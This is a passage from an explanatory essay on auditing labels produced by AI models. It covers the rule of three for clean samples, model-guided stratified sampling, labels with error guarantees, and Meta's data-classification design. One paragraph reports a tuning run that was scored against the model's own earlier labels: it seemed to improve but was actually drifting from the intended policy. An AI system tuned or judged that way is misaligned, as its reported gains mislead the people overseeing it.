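With 95% confidence, a clean sample rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary lies where n × ln(1 − p) equals ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the error rate is probably below

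3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents it as a reminder to surgeons who claimed that their series of operations had no deaths or complications.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, drew a strong conclusion from a small sample in which experts found no errors. They needed reference labels for 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. A human annotator, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each extracted the information. GPT-5 compared the three versions without being told their origin, wrote a final one and stated its confidence. Two experts divided up the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed GPT-5's decision on 35 of them. Both experts also checked 24 random items from the rest and confirmed all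 24.

Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from this that their reference labels are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation. But 24 error-free items show only that the error rate is below 3/24, or 12.5% (11.7% without the approximation), so as many as one in nine of the other labels could be wrong. If the 99.6% "validity rate" of Erlemann and colleagues means accuracy, supporting it would take about 750 error-free items, enough to show an error rate below 0.4%.

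The study also provides weak evidence that GPT-5's confidence was informative. The experts checked 64 items and overturned five decisions, all five in the low-confidence group. If confidence were unrelated to which decisions were overturned, all five would fall in that group by chance about 9% of the time.

The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If an auditor catches only a share c of the errors, the limit rises to about

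3/(c × n)

If an auditor catches only 45.5% of wrong labels, as the very experienced mammogram readers did, finding no errors in 750 items supports an error rate below about 0.9%, not 0.4%. Auditors should therefore label the sampled assets without seeing the model's answer. Asking them to confirm a decision, as the experts in the protocol study were asked to do, makes anchoring more likely.

The rule also helps to interpret an audit of decisions by AI reviewers. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge graph in which AI agents approve, revise or reject each fact before it enters. Two annotators then compared 120 facts with their sources, without knowing how each had been chosen. The agents had admitted 80 of them, and the other 40 came only from a version of the graph without this review. Of the 60 facts admitted unchanged, eight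 (13%) had no support in the source. None of the 20 revised facts lacked support, which Bykampadi and colleagues take as a sign that revision repairs facts. However, a sample of 20 with no errors rules out only error rates above about 15%, so the revised facts may be no better than the unchanged ones. The annotators also disagreed about source support for 15% of the facts, so they could not have reliably measured a much lower error rate.

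### Looking for 20 missed assets

In the invented inventory of 10,000 assets, the model labelled 9,526 "ordinary", including 20 that are critical. The table shows what an audit of a random sample of the "ordinary" labels would find.

| Labels checked | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Highest plausible error rate after a clean sample | Missed assets that this rate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 95% | 12.5% | 1,191 |
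| 100 | 81% | 3% | 286 |
| 300 | 53% | 1% | 95 |
| 750 | 19% | 0.4% | 38 |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |

If the model missed 20 assets, a sample of 300 labels would include none of them more than half the time. A sample with no misses would also be compatible with 95 missed assets, which would make the model's recall 65% instead of 90%. If reviewers had already checked the 200 least confident labels and found five of the 20 misses, a sample of 300 from the remaining labels would contain no misses 61% of the time. An auditor would have to check about 1,325 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original 20.

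Lawyers face the same difficulty when they need to show that a search has found most of the documents relevant to a case. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within 5 points takes a random sample with about 385 relevant documents in it. If 1% of the documents are relevant, that means checking 38,500. With 2% of assets critical, the same formula asks for 19,250 assets, almost twice as many as the invented inventory has. (A correction for small collections lowers this to about 6,600, still two thirds of the inventory.)

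Missed assets are easier to find when the errors share a cause. If ten of the 20 missed assets have "test" in their names, an auditor who finds one of them can search for the rest. But the error estimate must exclude the assets found by that search, because the auditor did not pick them at random.

### Using model votes to guide the sample

An auditor can also look harder where errors are more likely. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, use models' votes to organize the sample and leave the labelling to people. Four models judge every fact in a knowledge graph. Software averages the votes for each entity (the person, place or thing that the facts describe) and sorts the entities into up to ten groups, called strata, according to that average. It then draws random facts from the strata in proportion to their size, and people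 label those facts. The estimate is

accuracy = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of the facts × share of its sampled facts that are right)

Sampling continues until the margin of error is 5 points or less. This method saves work because a few checks are enough to describe a stratum whose facts are almost all true or almost all false.

| Graph | Facts that are right | Checks needed without strata | Checks needed with model-guided strata |
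|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 116 | 54 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 224 | 195 |
| FactBench | 28% | 252 | 200 |

The estimate is not calculated from the votes, so bad votes waste effort but do not bias the result. When Marchesin and colleagues replaced the votes on NELL with coin tosses, they needed 109 checks, about as many as without strata. The method assumes that the human labels are right and that the draws within each stratum are random.

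Using the models' votes as the estimate would have been much worse. DeepSeek-V3 judged 47% of the DBpedia facts to be true, when 85% were. A model's estimate can also be close by luck. Llama 3.1 8B put the accuracy of NELL at 88%, only three points too low, because the 57% of false facts it accepted nearly offset the 9% of true facts it rejected.

The models' votes on NELL cost $1 and cut the estimated cost of human labelling from $1,987 to $925. For graphs of 20 million facts, the researchers had the models judge only 50,000 and trained small programs to imitate their votes on the rest, which reduced the number of checks by 8% to 15%. Checking several facts about one entity also saves time, because the auditor has to identify the entity only once. Marchesin and colleagues estimate that it takes 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact. An auditor who has opened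 a server's records could check its business weight, exposure and owner together. But those labels may all be wrong for the same reason, so checking three labels on one server tells the auditor less about the inventory than checking three on different servers.

A margin of error of 5 percentage points is far too coarse for measuring missed critical assets, which make up 0.2% of the "ordinary" labels in the hypothetical inventory. Sampling strata in proportion to their size does not find more of these assets, so an auditor has to oversample the suspicious stratum.

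Suppose that a second model marks 526 of the 9,526 "ordinary" labels as doubtful, and that 12 of the 20 misses are among them. A plain random sample of 300 labels contains 0.6 misses on average. If the auditor instead takes 150 labels from the doubtful group and 150 from the other 9,000, the sample contains 3.6 misses on average, and the chance of finding none falls from 53% to under 2%.

The auditor then has to weight the results. If the doubtful sample contains three misses and the other sample none, the estimate is

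526 × 3/150 + 9,000 × 0/150 = 10.5 missed assets

Without weights, three misses in 300 would give an estimate of 95 missed assets in all. The weighted estimate is also less certain than it looks. Finding no errors in a sample of 150 puts the error rate among the other 9,000 labels below 2%, which still allows up to 180 missed assets. Both models agree on those 9,000 labels, so the errors they share remain the hardest to find.

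### Labels with an error guarantee

An audit can also determine how many labels the model may assign in the first place. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, promise that the share of wrong labels in a finished dataset will stay below a chosen level, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The method works in four steps:

1. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
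2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off, software uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the whole dataset that is both wrong and below that cut-off.
4. The software chooses the lowest cut-off at which this limit exceeds the permitted error. Experts label every item at or above it, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

The proof relies on the fact that raising the cut-off can only add errors, so there is one true cut-off at which the model's errors first exceed the permitted level. The software can go past it only if the upper limit calculated there is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% limit. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, but the experts then have to label more items.

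Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text tasks with GPT-4o and on two sets of images with an older image classifier. With up to 5% of labels allowed to be wrong, the method stayed within the limit and saved between 14% and 60% of the expert labels. A fixed uncertainty threshold was less dependable. On headlines about global warming, GPT-4o alone got 24.8% of the labels wrong. When experts labelled only the headlines with a reported uncertainty of 10% or more, 10.1% of the final labels were wrong. With a threshold of 5%, the error was 0.8%.

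The savings depend on the scores. On a task about political bias in news articles, using GPT-4o saved 14% of the expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 8%. The savings rose to 42% with a program that learned which of the two models to use for each article and how reliable its label was likely to be.

The guarantee in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) covers the dataset as a whole. In the political bias task, GPT-4o supplied only 14% of the labels. Because the method counts the expert labels as correct, a 5% error limit on the whole dataset would have allowed more than a third of GPT-4o's labels to be wrong.

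An overall error limit also works poorly for rare critical assets. In the invented inventory, 3.1% of the model's labels are wrong, so a 5% limit would probably leave all of them uncorrected, including the 20 misses.

A team could count only missed critical assets as errors and permit 0.1%, or ten in the inventory. By the rule of three, even a clean sample of fewer than 3,000 labels would leave the upper limit above 0.1% at every cut-off, and the method would send the whole inventory to experts. Candès and colleagues also offer a simpler formula for large samples:

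upper limit = average error in the sample + 1.645 × standard deviation / √(sample size)

If the sample contains no errors, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the limit is zero and the method accepts every label. In the invented inventory, more than half of all random samples of 300 would produce this result. For a rare error, a team needs the stricter calculation that the researchers used in their main tests of discrete labels.

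The guarantee also applies only to the collection that the random sample came from. An inventory changes as teams add servers and adopt new products, so a guarantee based on last year's sample does not cover this year's assets. Zhang, Huang and Jin designed their method for data that keeps changing, in their case cells on microscope slides. For each cell, software uses the model's output to make a shortlist of plausible labels. If the shortlist has at most one label, the cell needs no expert. Otherwise, an expert can choose from the shortlist later. Experts also label a random 10% of each batch, including cells that the software would have accepted. If the shortlists left out the true label too often, the software makes them longer for the next batch.

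On slides of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, the long-run error rate stayed below the 10% limit while up to 70% of the cells skipped expert review. The guarantee does not assume that new cells resemble old ones, but it covers only the long-run average, not any single batch. One version applies the limit to each true class separately, so that good results on many easy cells cannot offset errors on a rare cell type. Applied to the class "critical", it would limit the share of critical assets that the system mislabels. But a 10% audit of the invented inventory would include only about 20 critical assets, which would give the software little data for its adjustments.

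### Meta's asset classifier

In June 2026, Meta described the most complete published design for labelling assets. Its classifier labels data, for example as personal, so that other software can enforce rules about who may use it and how long to keep it. The assets include table columns, log fields, inputs to machine learning models and datasets derived from other datasets.

A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs strict protection, or the time after which a cache (a store of temporary copies) should discard an entry. When a model mistook a cache's "age" for personal data, better instructions did not reliably fix the error. The error disappeared once the model's input included the code that defined the field and the systems the data came from.

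Because a model given dozens of raw facts tends to lose the important ones, software first prepares an "evidence brief". For a field named "email_address", the brief might contain:

- for personal data: the values look like e-mail addresses (weight 0.9)
- for personal data: the field feeds a log of user activity (weight 0.8)
- against: an infrastructure team owns the field (weight 0.3)

The software removes any privacy label the field already has, since the model could otherwise copy the old label instead of using the evidence. Meta calls this masking. The software also keeps masked information out of automatically learned rules, and a person has to review any hand-written rule that relies on it.

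Fixed rules decide about 85% of cases within milliseconds. The model handles the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous. Each of these cases takes seconds and uses about 400 times as much computing as a case decided by rules, so the model accounts for about 99% of all the computing used. Meta therefore has a strong financial reason to turn the model's behaviour into rules, in addition to its stated aim of making decisions easy to reproduce. In one review, its staff replayed an old decision from the stored evidence and version numbers without running the model again.

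To check quality, a larger model, separate from the classifier, judges the asset under three different prompts. With the first, it classifies the asset directly. With the second, it criticizes the evidence before deciding. With the third, it uses only facts such as ownership and data flow and ignores names and descriptions. The majority verdict is used. Meta calls the three judges independent, but they run on the same model and receive the same brief, so they can share the model's errors and any gaps in the evidence. The third prompt is the most useful safeguard because a misleading name cannot directly influence its verdict.

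Any of six conditions sends a decision to a person:

- The model's confidence is too low, after a comparison of its past scores with how often it was right.
- The three verdicts produce no clear majority or agree poorly.
- The proposed label is a rare, sensitive category for which a miss would be costly.
- The label changes when software hides a single weak piece of evidence.
- A proposed rule could reduce the protection of sensitive data.
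- The program that supervises the tuning of the classifier has paused because quality is falling, or has found a basic problem with the labels or categories.

Like Erlemann and colleagues' stakes trigger, the rare-category condition cannot catch a sensitive field that the classifier labels ordinary with high confidence. The hidden-evidence test is better able to catch such a field because it does not rely on the model's confidence or its choice of label. Many of the cases that a rule decides probably meet none of the six conditions. For those, the main safeguard is a nightly process that samples past decisions and compares them with human-reviewed labels.

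### From corrections to rules

Meta's system proposes a rule when a pattern in the labels looks stable. A rule based on one field needs at least two matching assets, and at least 80% of the matches must have the same label. A rule that combines several conditions needs ten examples and 95% agreement. Rules that meet these thresholds are only candidates. Even ten error-free examples drawn at random would not rule out an error rate of 25%, and these examples are not random, because the system searched for patterns that fit them.

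Each candidate rule must therefore pass a test on reviewed labels that the system did not use to find it. It then runs in "shadow mode", where the system records the rule's decisions without acting on them. A person must approve any rule that could change the protection of sensitive data. In one case, a broad rule increased the share of assets the system could label automatically but found fewer of the sensitive ones in shadow mode. Staff narrowed it before it took effect. A mistake in an approved rule affects every asset that matches it, as with the queries of Engelberg and colleagues.

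Meta keeps its reference labels apart from the model's output. People settle uncertain and high-risk cases, and their decisions go into a separate record that keeps earlier versions when a label changes. The model's labels never become reference labels automatically. Meta once scored a tuning run without this separation, using labels that the same model had produced earlier, and the results seemed to improve. When staff rescored the run against a fixed set of human-reviewed labels, they found that the apparent gains were a drift away from the intended policy.

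In the invented inventory, such a false improvement could arise if the model's own labels served as the reference, because its 20 missed critical assets would count as correct. A new prompt that found ten of them would appear to make ten new errors, while one that repeated all 20 mistakes would get a perfect score. Tuning would then favour prompts that reproduce the model's earlier labels.

Human approval does not fully solve this, because reviewers who saw the model's answer may have copied its mistakes. Babaeipour and colleagues also used GPT-4o to produce one of the candidate annotations for the reference labels, to serve as the baseline for their own system, and to score the results. Any mistake GPT-4o tends to make could therefore affect both the reference labels and the scores.

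A review queue gives a distorted picture of the model's accuracy. In the invented inventory, 2.5% of the "ordinary" labels in the queue are wrong, compared with 0.16% of those outside it. Corrections from the queue can still help a team improve prompts and write rules, but the team then needs other labels to test the result. Reviewers in the same example also wrongly downgrade about seven critical assets. If those decisions became reference labels, a model that rated the assets correctly would be marked wrong. Two such decisions could be enough to suggest a rule in Meta's system, although the rule would still have to pass the later tests. A second opinion is therefore more useful on a label that will enter the reference set than on one that affects a single asset.

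Meta does not publish how accurate its reviewers are, how often they agree, or how many errors remain in the labels that no person checks. It also does not say how large the nightly sample is or whether it is random. Staff deliberately picked rare, borderline and misleading cases as the initial examples. These are good for teaching and testing a classifier but cannot show how often it is wrong on ordinary traffic.

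The 85% figure is the share of cases that rules decide, not the share they decide correctly, and Meta warns against confusing the two. Meta also reports that another of its teams chose the design after comparing it with three alternatives, but it gives no figures from that comparison. An outsider could judge the labels in each category from how many randomly chosen decisions people checked and how many of those were wrong.
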